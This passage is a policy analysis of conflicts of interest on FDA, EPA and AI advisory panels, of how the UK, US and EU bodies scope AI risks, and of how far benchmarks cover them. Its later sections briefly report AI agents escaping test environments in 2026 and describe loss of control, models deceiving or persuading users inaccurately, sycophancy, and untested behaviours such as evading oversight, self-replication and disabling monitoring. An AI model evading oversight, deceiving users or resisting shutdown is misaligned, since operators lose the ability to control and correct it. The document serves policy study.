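The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs. The members vote in public, and many of their financial ties are on record, so researchers can check whether members' votes are related to those ties. The agency fully follows the committees' recommendations 84% of the time, according to *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024).

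Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting expert had declared a conflict of interest. Of these meetings, 76 included a yes-or-no vote on a specific product that the researchers could use. They compared the votes in several ways:

- Meetings with more conflicted members were no more likely to favour the drug.
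- Leaving out everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four. It would not have changed the outcome of any vote.
- Within the same meeting, members with any conflict were 10% more likely than the others to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval: 3% to 17%).
- Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug (12% to 28%).
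- Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings were suitable for that comparison.

The result for competitors is odd, since people voting for their own profit should oppose a rival's drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of sympathy with the industry. If so, some of the apparent financial bias comes from advisers' existing views.

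A small bias can still decide a close vote. The study did not cover a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, where members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It estimated how different financial ties changed the odds of voting for the drug's maker, compared with members who had no ties. The last column shows what each result would mean if 60% of members without ties voted in favour.

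| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Share voting in favour, if 60% of members without ties do |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the drug's maker | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64%, but chance could explain the difference |
| Seat on an advisory board, only for the maker | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

A tie to one company therefore seems to matter much more than ties to several. Pham-Kanter's sample was large enough to detect an effect that Lurie and colleagues had too few meetings to find. Neither study shows whether money changed anyone's mind or companies hired people who already liked their products. This hardly matters to an official choosing a panel, because the tie helps predict the vote either way.

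However, a later study, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019), found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but the reverse under a broader one. Members' expertise explained their votes better than money did. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on members' votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. The odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial ties as for other speakers.

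Money can also reach a committee indirectly, through the advocacy groups its patient and consumer representatives work with. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of 234 meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took drug companies' money. At 11% of meetings, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. Often nobody disclosed the tie at the meeting. The study didn't test whether these ties affected votes.

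### How far this applies to AI

Advisers' financial stakes can be far larger in AI than in drug regulation. In one FDA sample, the median financial interest of members whom the agency allowed to take part despite a conflict was $14,500. A former employee of a frontier developer may hold shares worth millions, so conflicts could have larger effects in AI than those found in the drug studies.

Pham-Kanter's result about ties to several companies may not apply either. When a committee votes on one company's drug, a competitor may lose what the maker gains, so an adviser's ties to both can favor opposite votes. AI panels often advise on matters that affect all developers in the same way, such as whether to require testing before release. On those matters, each additional tie to a developer would give an adviser another reason to give the same answer.

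FDA committees also answer a fixed question using clinical trial data. The evidence on whether a future model might escape its operators' control is thinner, so an adviser's prior views probably matter more there and money less. Canen and Iaryczower's study of how 15 FDA committees reached their recommendations suggests that such views can matter a great deal. They judged four of the committees more likely to be wrong than right, almost entirely because of how members weighed approving a bad product against rejecting a good one, rather than because of poor information.

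Researchers can't repeat the drug studies on AI panels, because these panels have so far published almost no individual votes. If the European Commission published its panel members' votes alongside their declarations of interest, with secrets removed, researchers could begin to look for the same patterns within a few years. But members might vote more cautiously if a future employer could read the record.

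### The cost in competence

The most serious objection to strict independence rules is that the people who know frontier AI best have often worked for its makers or taken their money. A panel that excluded everyone with such ties might be poorly informed.

The FDA has the same difficulty, because it and the drug companies want the same experts. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) scored 124 members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members who needed a waiver (permission to take part despite a conflict) scored 0.40 on average, and the others 0.31. The study also looked for people who could replace 17 of the members with waivers and found 70 with enough expertise, but many of them would have needed waivers too. It called the prospect of a conflict-free panel "speculative". The FDA had commissioned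 the study and had an interest in defending its waivers, but Cooper and Golec's results are similar. They found that after Congress restricted waivers in 2007, average expertise fell sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval, which Congress presumably did not intend.

Research funding shows a similar trade-off. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied the scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. They favoured work close to their own, but they were also better at judging it, and the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the bias. In Li's 2013 draft, which covers almost 100,000 applications, ignoring the connections between reviewers' work and the applications would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2 to 3%.

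The FDA evidence also gives some support to stricter rules. Ackerley and colleagues found no relationship between members' financial stakes and their expertise, so an agency could exclude members with the largest conflicts without losing its best people. In the study by Lurie and colleagues, seven of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008) that the agency relied heavily on word of mouth to find candidates and might have recruited more easily by searching more widely.

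Searching more widely would help less in AI, because very few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model. But panels need that experience for only some of their work. A biologist can judge a recipe for a pathogen, and a security specialist can judge an attack on a network, without having worked for a developer.

### Disclosure, recusal, non-voting experts and cooling-off periods

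**Disclosure** is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest when used alone. When the FDA began requiring more detailed statements in 2002, committee members complied almost completely, but the rates of conflict and exclusion hardly changed. Disclosure may even backfire. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), advisers earned more when other people overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who kept it secret, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure works better when someone acts on it, for instance by removing the adviser from a decision.

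**Recusal** means that a member steps aside from a particular matter. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) counted 15 recusals among 496 invitations to 17 recent meetings of the committees that review opioids. Recusal can remove the expert a committee most needs. A meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Recusal also works better for decisions about one company's model than for general rules, which affect the whole industry and could require half the panel to step aside.

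**Non-voting experts** can supply knowledge without deciding the outcome. FDA committees may include an industry representative who has no vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. In April 2025 the agency's head announced that it would remove these representatives wherever the law allowed. Non-voting experts can still sway the vote, since Canen and Iaryczower found that discussion with the agency's and the company's specialists greatly improves the committees' accuracy. This is a reason to let company staff answer questions, and also for the panel to discuss its conclusions after they have left.

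**Cooling-off periods** keep people away from matters that involve a former employer for a fixed time. American ethics rules generally treat such a tie as a possible source of partiality for one year. In AI, a year is long enough for much of what someone knows about a company's models to go out of date. Waiting also does nothing about shares, and if companies tend to hire people who already agree with them, it won't change those people's views. (Officials who leave for jobs in industry raise a separate problem.)

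A workable rule for an AI panel would combine several of these approaches. Members would sell their shares in AI companies before joining, and former employees would stay out of decisions about their old company for a year. Current employees could answer questions but not vote. The panel would probably lose some wealthy candidates who didn't want to sell their shares, but it would keep most of the expertise.

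Officials have to explain how they apply any conflict-of-interest rule. GAO found that in 2019 the FDA withdrew its guidance on judging advisory committee members' financial conflicts and still hadn't replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after a law required new guidance. The public can read the FDA's conflict-of-interest waivers but can't tell whether the agency grants them consistently.

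### An independence rule that reshaped a panel

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. Members with grants had to give up either the grant or their seat. Pruitt argued that people who depended on the agency's money couldn't give it independent advice.

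The argument has some merit, because a scientist might hesitate to criticise an agency that will decide on their next grant. But the rule exempted state, tribal and local government agencies that received grants, and it placed no new limits on people who worked for industries the EPA regulates. University scientists hold many of the grants, so the rule mainly affected them. GAO reported in 2019 that the academic share of the agency's Science Advisory Board had fallen by more than 20 percentage points since January 2017. The rule was only part of the reason, since the new administration also chose different people when members' terms ended.

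Three federal courts ruled against the EPA in early 2020. In February a district court in New York held that the agency had given no reasoned explanation for the change. In March an appeals court in Boston, unlike the one in the 2008 trade-committee case, held that judges could review whether the rule left committees fairly balanced. In April the appeals court in Washington found that the EPA had not explained why it was departing from existing ethics rules, which had long allowed grant-holders to serve. The EPA decided not to appeal the New York ruling, and the ban ended. The New York and Washington rulings dealt with the agency's reasoning, so a better-explained ban might have survived.

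A government could reshape an AI panel in the same way, deliberately or by accident. If it excluded everyone who had accepted free computing credits from a developer, it would lose many academics who experiment on frontier models and keep those who only write about them. Before adopting such a rule, officials could test it on the current members and publish a list of who would leave, by discipline, sector and source of funding. If the list came disproportionately from one group, the rule may be changing the panel's balance as well as protecting its independence.

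### Philanthropic money

Much of the independent research on catastrophic risks from AI depends on a few donors. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows working in congressional offices and federal agencies.

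Critics objected that a single donor was steering Washington's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also argued that the licensing favoured by some people in the donor's network would protect the leading developers from smaller competitors. They pointed out that the donor had ties to those developers, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

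Horizon replied that it didn't choose fellows for their opinions and that its funders had no say in where the fellows worked. Defenders of such funding also argue that a foundation has no product to sell, that many grantees want rules that AI companies oppose, and that without foundation money more experts would depend on those companies. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

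The defenders are right that a grant from a foundation is usually a weaker financial conflict than a salary from a developer. But it can still limit career independence, since a researcher whose next grant depends on one donor has a reason not to conclude that the donor's main worry is mistaken. The donor probably chooses people who already share its views more often than it changes anyone's mind, and people who share views are likely to make correlated errors. By the formula above, twelve advisers whose errors have an average correlation of 0.05 are worth about 7.7 independent ones. If a common donor and outlook raise the correlation to 0.3, the twelve are worth about 2.8.

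Banning foundation-funded experts would repeat the EPA's mistake by removing many of the people who have studied the worst risks most closely. Limiting how many members may depend on the same main donor, much as the UN panel limits shared affiliations, would do less damage. Members would have to declare who funds the organisations they work for. Kanter and Mankowitz found that the public has no way to learn this about patient and consumer representatives at the FDA.

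## How a body's remit decides which risks it examines

Even an adviser with no conflict of interest from shares, donors or a former employer can help only with the questions that an oversight body asks. Those questions depend largely on the body's remit, meaning the risks and tasks that a government tells or allows it to work on. A risk usually goes unexamined because of the body's founding text, the threshold that selects models for testing, the limits of what testers can measure, or the budget, and seldom because a government excludes it by name.

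### Four ways the range narrows

When the US Commerce Department re-established its testing centre in June 2025, it told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The department also made the centre industry's main point of contact in the government, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows American science policy. The word "demonstrable" covers dangers that testers have already seen in a model, but may exclude those that might arrive with next year's models. A body that waits for a demonstration starts building its tests late. For example, an official could have argued in mid-2025 that loss of control over AI agents was still hypothetical, but not after agents broke out of test environments in 2026.

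The founding text also affects whom the centre works with. The centre leads a taskforce on national security testing, which began with experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. This original group included no agency for employment or civil rights. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST. A later commerce secretary could change the centre's tasks with a new announcement, unless Congress sets them in law by passing the bill from the House Science Committee (2026).

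The American executive order of June 2026 sets a threshold that limits which risks officials examine, as well as which models. Its classified benchmark tests "advanced cyber capabilities", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes an assessment of offensive and defensive cyber operations. A new model that was poor at hacking but could coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus would fall below the threshold, and the order's testing scheme would give officials no reason to look at it again.

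A focus on measurable harms also narrows the range of risks a body examines, though less visibly. The AI Security Institute has a team that studies how society copes with AI. According to the institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team concentrates on harms that it can "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against". It began with overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. This is a sensible rule for a small team, because a minister can do little with a study that doesn't show whether a harm is growing. But it favours harms that leave records, such as fraud, which banks count, over those that nobody counts, such as decisions that officials would have made differently without a chatbot.

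Hacking is easier to test than complex social issues because a model either gets into the network or doesn't. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face told a parliamentary inquiry that such issues were "frankly impossible" to quantify or evaluate robustly. Extreme risks can be just as hard to measure. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told the same inquiry that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risks from AI. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) records both remarks.

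Secrecy also leads public bodies to focus on weapons risks. In AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. This is a good reason for a public body to start with those tests and leave social harms to universities. But secrecy also makes the body's choices harder to check, and AISI publishes almost nothing about its methods for chemical and biological testing.

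A body's budget limits how many of the remaining risks it can examine. In February 2024 AISI had about two dozen researchers and could not evaluate every released model, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024). It chose models partly by the computing power used to train them, and began with risks for which it had its own specialists or could find partners. Its budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, but 86.6% was capital spending, leaving about £4.8 million for running costs such as salaries. A team that can afford to hire hackers and biologists but no economists will probably not learn much about AI's effects on jobs. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reports funding of £66 million a year and studies a wider range of risks than it did in 2024.

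### What Britain set out to examine

AISI's remit began broad. In the foreword to the founding paper of November 2023, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology and could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". Under the heading "Evaluation priorities", the paper then listed four areas for early tests:

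- abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, such as hacking, chemistry, biology and disinformation;
- effects on society, including manipulation, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of models' safeguards;
- loss of control.

Jobs and concentrated power are missing from the list, though both are prominent in the foreword. This is probably because testers can measure a model's hacking skill but not its effect on who will hold power in ten years.

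The institute's list of risks included bias, and ministers publicised this. At the launch, the UK government said the institute would provide tools to analyse training data for bias. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised work on everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to a later article in The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

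AISI then did some of this work. In one experiment, its researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities and asked a language model to recommend a career for each. Within each profile, they changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. If a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested a career as a diplomat in 93% of cases and as a historian in only 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% for diplomat and 74% for historian. The researchers also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer ones produced better images but still showed the stereotypes. A request for "a poor white person" sometimes still produced mostly non-white faces.

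These studies were small, and they tested career recommendations in simulated chats rather than effects on people's actual careers. But they show that at least some forms of discrimination can be measured at modest cost, so if AISI later stopped looking for discrimination, it was not because measuring it was too difficult.

### The Lords' complaint of 2024

On 2 February 2024, a week before AISI described those experiments, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had moved "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It said concerns about existential risk (a threat to human life worldwide) were exaggerated, and warned that they must not distract from dangers that were already apparent. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, did not want Britain to miss opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", according to ITPro's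 *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*.

The risks the committee considered more urgent were cyberattacks, terrorism, AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation. Lyric Jain, who runs a company that counters disinformation, estimated that Russia's online campaign around the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that private individuals could now produce comparable material for $1,000. The peers also asked AISI to develop ways to identify and reduce harms to society, and asked the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to AISI.

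The committee still considered extreme risks. It thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It judged catastrophes, which it defined roughly as more than 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in damage, unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. It wanted AISI to publish warning indicators for catastrophes and called for mandatory tests of the riskiest models.

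The complaint described the government's rhetoric better than AISI's work. Donelan's foreword quoted a wartime codebreaker who said it was sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. But only one of AISI's four workstreams in early 2024 dealt with loss of control, and McLean told the peers that the government's work as a whole remained balanced. The committee had a stronger case about omissions, because AISI had no workstream on terrorism, fraud or child abuse images. During 2023 the government had also closed two advisory groups with broader interests, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, while it set up the taskforce's board, which included many security officials. A minister attributed the closures to a need for agility.

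The committee's distinction between near-term and distant risks has not held up well. It classed AI that makes ordinary hacking cheaper as a near-term risk, and AI that carries out sophisticated attacks largely by itself as a possible catastrophic risk, because AI could not yet do this. Little more than two years later, models completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A body that had prepared only for the near-term risks might have had good tests for phishing emails but none for autonomous attacks.

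### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous summer, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change".

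The government had taken up the Lords' concern about crime but rejected their request for more attention to society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect people, told The Independent that the explicit exclusion of bias was deeply concerning. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn public opinion against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade". He argued that if the government ignored what data goes into models, the most powerful internet platforms would be left to decide.

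Other critics wanted different changes. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to the closer partnership with the defence ministry's scientists, arguing that frontier models themselves have security weaknesses. ITIF, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped organisations adopt the technology, and criticised the continued focus on "narrow AI risk". Critics agreed that the new institute was too narrow, but some meant that it covered too few dangers, while ITIF thought it focused too much on danger.

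Defending the renaming, a government spokesperson told UKTN (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards*) that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". Ten days after the renaming, Kyle also said in a written statement to Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the department was dealing with bias and free speech elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, the checking of AI systems before and during use.

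### Whether the government's defence holds

The claim about priorities is wrong for bias. The founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under "Evaluation priorities", and the career-advice experiment was part of one of only three case studies that AISI described in February 2024. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that AISI had also invited grant applications on these subjects. The government could fairly have said that bias was never the main priority. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, had told the Lords committee that national security problems should come first, and by February 2024 AISI was already giving more weight to how models affect people's minds and beliefs. The government has a better case on freedom of speech, which neither the founding paper nor the 2024 account lists as an area for testing. But mentioning the two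 together made it look as though AISI was not giving up any work it had done.

The claim that the department was handling bias elsewhere had little support in 2025 and has less now. The Lords committee put the Fairness Innovation Challenge at £400,000, while AISI now spends 165 times as much a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because equality and data protection law also apply to AI and their regulators have their own budgets. But a competition for remedies doesn't test frontier models, and a regulator that acts on a complaint about one employer's hiring software may learn little about the underlying model. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias and had received no reply by publication.

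In July 2026 the government broke up the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* explains that AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, while policy on online safety and misinformation went to the culture department. In the same reorganisation, the Office for Equality and Opportunity left the Cabinet Office for the local government ministry. The government's fact sheet doesn't mention who takes over the work on bias in AI. The general law still protects job applicants rejected by a biased system, but no British body appears to be responsible for testing frontier models for discrimination before release.

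AISI has continued to study risks to society, despite fears that it would stop altogether. Meyer reported in 2025 that it was no longer monitoring societal risks and seemed to have dropped the danger of AI running out of control, but Kyle's letter expressly included risks "from the models themselves". The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published later that year, lists six areas of risk: hacking, science with military uses, crime, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. Societal resilience was new in 2025 and includes threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, so AISI's work on jobs became broader after the government had announced a narrower focus.

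The human influence team studies manipulation, emotional attachment to chatbots, and subtler steering for commercial or political ends. In one study, a detective chats with another player, who has been told either to be honest or to deceive, and tries to work out that player's gender. A chatbot can play either part, so researchers can compare its skill at lying and at catching liars with a person's. In a much larger study, published in *Science* and featured on the AI Security Institute's website, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 different models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make what the models said less accurate. More recently, the AI Security Institute has worked on models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and in May 2026 it announced research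 with Microsoft on societal resilience.

One item on the agenda is very close to the abandoned work on bias. AISI plans to study whether people who ask AI for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. In 2024 it asked whether a model's career advice depended on the parents' jobs. One study could answer both questions if researchers recorded the participants' backgrounds, so excluding bias probably saves little money. It mainly makes it unclear what AISI would do if it found that poorer users got worse advice. Kyle said the work "doesn't centre on" bias, which would still allow AISI to publish such a result, but staff who have heard ministers disown the subject may prefer not to look for it.

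### The EU's list and the search for further risks

Britain changed AISI's remit with a press release. The EU's AI Act instead defines a category called "systemic risk" but doesn't fully specify which risks belong to it. A systemic risk must arise specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other firms build on the models.

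The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns this definition into work for companies. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess for each of its models in this class:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents**, where a model makes them much easier to cause or much more harmful.
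- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, where a model enables large and sophisticated attacks, for example on power or water systems.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must also look for others:

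1. It compiles a list of risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider general research, what it knows about this model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel.
2. It analyses each risk, including what could cause it, how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
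3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
4. It treats those like the four named ones. It works out scenarios in which the harm could happen, gathers evidence about the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The code's examples of risks that might be listed in the first step include discrimination, damage to public mental health, threats to economic security and democratic processes, and concentration of power. The first draft, of November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside hacking and weapons, but the drafters later moved it to the examples. Discrimination thus became a lower priority in Brussels at about the same time as in London, though in Brussels it remained part of the search for risks.

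This procedure could catch a danger that nobody had thought of in 2025, and neither Britain nor the United States has a comparable one. Its main weakness is that the company makes the decision in step three, and every risk it adds means more work and may delay the release. The company can also use the definition to argue against adding social harms. Small and old models discriminate too, so a developer can say that discrimination doesn't arise specifically from its model's advanced capabilities. The AI Act deals with biased recruitment and credit scoring mainly through separate rules for high-risk uses, which apply to particular systems rather than to the general-purpose models they are built on.

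Companies must describe their search for further risks in a report to the AI Office, so officials can see whether it was serious and object if it wasn't. The Scientific Panel can also submit evidence about a neglected risk, which the company must then consider. But the panel's first planned work covers the same four risks that the code already names, so the search for others still depends mostly on the companies.

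### What each body covers

The table compares the risks the bodies have taken on, according to their public documents. An entry of "no" means the risk lies outside the body's stated scope, although staff may come across it in other work.

| Risk | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) | Testing under the US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, named in the code | Yes, the only subject |
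| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, mostly unpublished | Yes | Yes, named in the code | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not named, but some related work | Yes, named in the code | No |
| Manipulation | Yes | Only foreign influence through adversaries' models | Yes, named in the code | No |
| Discrimination | Not a focus since February 2025 | No | Only if a company's search, or the AI Office, identifies it as systemic | No |
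| Jobs | Monitored as part of societal resilience | No | Not named; "economic security" is an example for the search | No |
| Concentration of power | In the 2023 foreword, but not among the six risk areas | No | An example for the search | No |

The executive order's column understates American coverage, because CAISI can test the same models for biological or chemical dangers under its own agreements with developers. CAISI has also moved closer to the question of control than its founding text suggests. NIST lists guidance from the centre on preparing for and responding to incidents during model training and evaluation.

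Concentration of power has the weakest coverage of the seven risks, although a British minister put it in the opening paragraphs of AISI's founding paper. Testing a single model would probably show little about it. Evidence would have to come from contracts, market shares and how governments use AI, and a team of model testers has neither the skills nor the access to collect it.

In September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Among other things, it measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often. Testers could use a similar method to check for other political or social slants, including in American models, but CAISI's remit covers malign influence only when it comes from an adversary's AI.

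## Finding the risks that no body covers

A government can check that its oversight bodies cover every danger on a list and still miss one that nobody listed. It can use longer lists from outside its own departments and measure how many of those dangers its tests and laws cover. It also needs a way for reports of unexpected harm to reach an official who has to act on them.

### Two lists to check against

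Researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database first released in 2024. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched research databases for documents that classify AI risks, read 91 in full and kept 43. By December 2025 they had added another 31 that experts recommended. They extracted 1,725 risks from these documents and adapted an existing classification until it covered every risk that was described clearly enough. The resulting classification has seven domains and 24 narrower categories.

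| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; worse performance for some groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
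| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; interactions between AI agents |

The documents covered an average of only eight of the 24 categories, so an agency that adopts a single published framework will probably miss most of them. Only 7% of the documents discussed interactions between AI agents. Of the risks the documents described, 62% arise after a model's release and only 13% arise before it. The limited attention to pre-release risks looks unfortunate after 2026, when agents got out of companies' own test environments.

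The repository compiles risks from other people's lists, so it can't include a danger that nobody has described. It does not rank risks by likelihood or severity, and its compilers left out documents that were not in English or were about a single industry.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) chose the subjects of the second list by judgement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. This list is shorter than the first because the report concentrates on risks from the most advanced models. It is therefore a better guide to what a frontier testing body should examine first, but less useful for finding risks that a whole government might be missing.

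An official could record for each of the 24 categories which body is responsible, when it last ran a test and what the test covered. Someone should have to explain each blank, though some blanks would be reasonable. Model testers, for example, have little to contribute on data centres' electricity use, which energy regulators already deal with.

### What the tests cover

A risk can be on every list and still go almost untested. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much benchmarks test for the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. It used five benchmarks chosen from those that five leading companies reported publicly, plus a newer one. The six contained 194,955 questions.

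Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions according to the traits each one tested. They used 22 model traits from the code, such as skill at hacking or a tendency to make things up. A language model whose labels closely matched the experts' then labelled the full set. The researchers decided which traits contribute to each risk, and a question could count towards more than one risk.

| Risk | Questions on any related trait | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct traits |
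|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving people |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of these threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because most of it comes from general-knowledge questions, where the researchers treated a wrong answer as a sign that the model makes things up. Only 642 questions, about a third of 1%, dealt with manipulation directly, so the benchmarks barely covered any of the four risks. The figure for loss of control also overstates coverage. Of the 844 questions, 813 concerned misalignment with human values, and most of those came from philosophy exams, which don't test whether a model would disable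 its monitoring.

The study left out the specialised and often confidential tests that companies run with outside evaluators. Counting questions is also crude, because one simulated attack on a corporate network can reveal more about a model's hacking ability than a thousand multiple-choice questions. Even so, a regulator who relied on these popular benchmarks in 2025 would have learned almost nothing about loss of control.

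Newer tests cover more. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the code's four risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 items from them. They reworded each item and placed it in a simulated workplace. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst answer to each item instead of its average. However, they chose the benchmarks to fit the four risks, so their index cannot reveal a fifth risk. In a survey of 21 users, only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent.

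*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists 40 benchmarks. Six mainly test autonomy and control, and nine mainly test interactions between agents. None of the 40 checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses the record of a long task to save space.

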